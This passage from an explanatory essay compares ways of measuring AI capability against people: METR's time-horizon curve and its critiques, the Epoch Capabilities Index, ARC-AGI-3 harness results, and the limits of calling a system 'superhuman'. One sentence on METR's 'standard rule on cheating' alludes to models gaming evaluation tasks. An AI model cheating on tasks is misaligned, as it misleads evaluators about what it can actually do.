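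Kosoy's bounded version also penalizes programs for the time and memory they use. The time penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so a brute-force search over $n$ bits adds about as much as writing those $n$ bits into the program. This fixes a weakness of the random-program baseline, which ignores running time. If each doubling of running time adds one bit, a short program that plays perfect chess by searching $10^{40}$ positions gets a time penalty of about 133 bits.

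### METR's time horizon

Researchers who compare people with current AI systems mostly use more ordinary tests, but each test still needs a baseline, an ordering and a domain.

| Measure | Baseline | Ordering | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Skilled people's working time | Success above failure on each task | Mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None, though other models help set the scale | Higher benchmark scores | The benchmarks Epoch includes |
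| ARC-AGI-3 | Human play | Closer to human performance | Unfamiliar interactive games |

None of these baselines is a probability distribution over outcomes, so none of the scores is in bits.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, but no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a capable new hire two hours. METR runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

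$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$, the model has a one in three chance on a four-hour task. It reaches an 80% chance only on tasks of 30 minutes or less.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, which is usually much shorter. METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, which avoids the problem we had with summed bits.

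The choice of tasks affects the results considerably. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that an error as large as the typical difference between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

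Equal multiples of human time also do not represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

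By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The following month, it estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard rule on cheating. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

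Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A horizon of 11 hours therefore doesn't describe a model's ability at every kind of work.

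### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses the pattern of scores on many benchmarks to place models on one scale. Its index assumes that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and fits a curve of the form

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $a_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has taken the medium one and a hard one, their scores on the medium one connect the two.

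Epoch AI (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier and about 126 for GPT-4 in 2023. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings, so these scores don't show that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Comparing rates of growth makes more sense, because their ratio doesn't depend on the zero or the unit. In November, METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

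The index handles benchmarks with different ceilings better than a plain average does, because a benchmark that every model has nearly mastered hardly affects the ranking of the strongest ones. But it assumes that one number can summarize each model, which doesn't work well for a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at judgement. The index also has no human baseline, so we can't tell from Astra's score of 167 alone whether it performs better or worse than a person.

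### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 directly compares AI systems with people. It consists of interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games, and AI systems score higher if they play as efficiently as people do. The domain is narrow, but the benchmark is meant to test how well a system deals with something new, which is close to what Chollet calls intelligence.

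In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. It scored 99.9% with another harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing its context. When the test came out in March, the best score was below 1%.

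The model was the same both times, so each figure describes a whole system rather than the model alone, as Armstrong said of exhaustive search. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, because they all use the same harness. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know what they could achieve with Astra, provided they can use OpenAI's features. It isn't obvious that a standard harness makes the comparison with humans fairer, because people also bring their own ways of remembering and taking notes.

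### What "superhuman" leaves out

At chess it seems clear enough what "superhuman" means, because the best engines beat everyone. In other domains it often depends on which humans we use as the baseline. CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Measured against those four, it scores 2 bits, because one in four is at least as good as the program. If the baseline is the whole population, and only one person in a thousand is a radiologist, it scores about 12 bits.

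If no living person is as good as a system, the probability in the formula is zero and the score is infinite. A human baseline can therefore show that a chess engine is superhuman, but not by how much, or whether next year's engine is better. We need Elo ratings or a baseline of random policies to measure those differences.

We also have to say which tasks we mean. Stockfish beats any grandmaster from the normal starting position, but it lost nine games in ten to titotal when it started without its queen. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need extensive human help.

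Resources can change the answer just as much. On the first ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, while paid online workers averaged about 64% on a comparable set. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost roughly \$3,000 per puzzle, while a person could do one for about \$5. So o3 was superhuman only if we ignored the budget. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at \$0.52 a puzzle, so we no longer have to ignore the budget to call AI superhuman on this test.

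Time to think matters for AI systems too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimates that Astra's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. A person who had to answer immediately, without paper, would also do much worse than METR's professionals, who could work on a task for hours.
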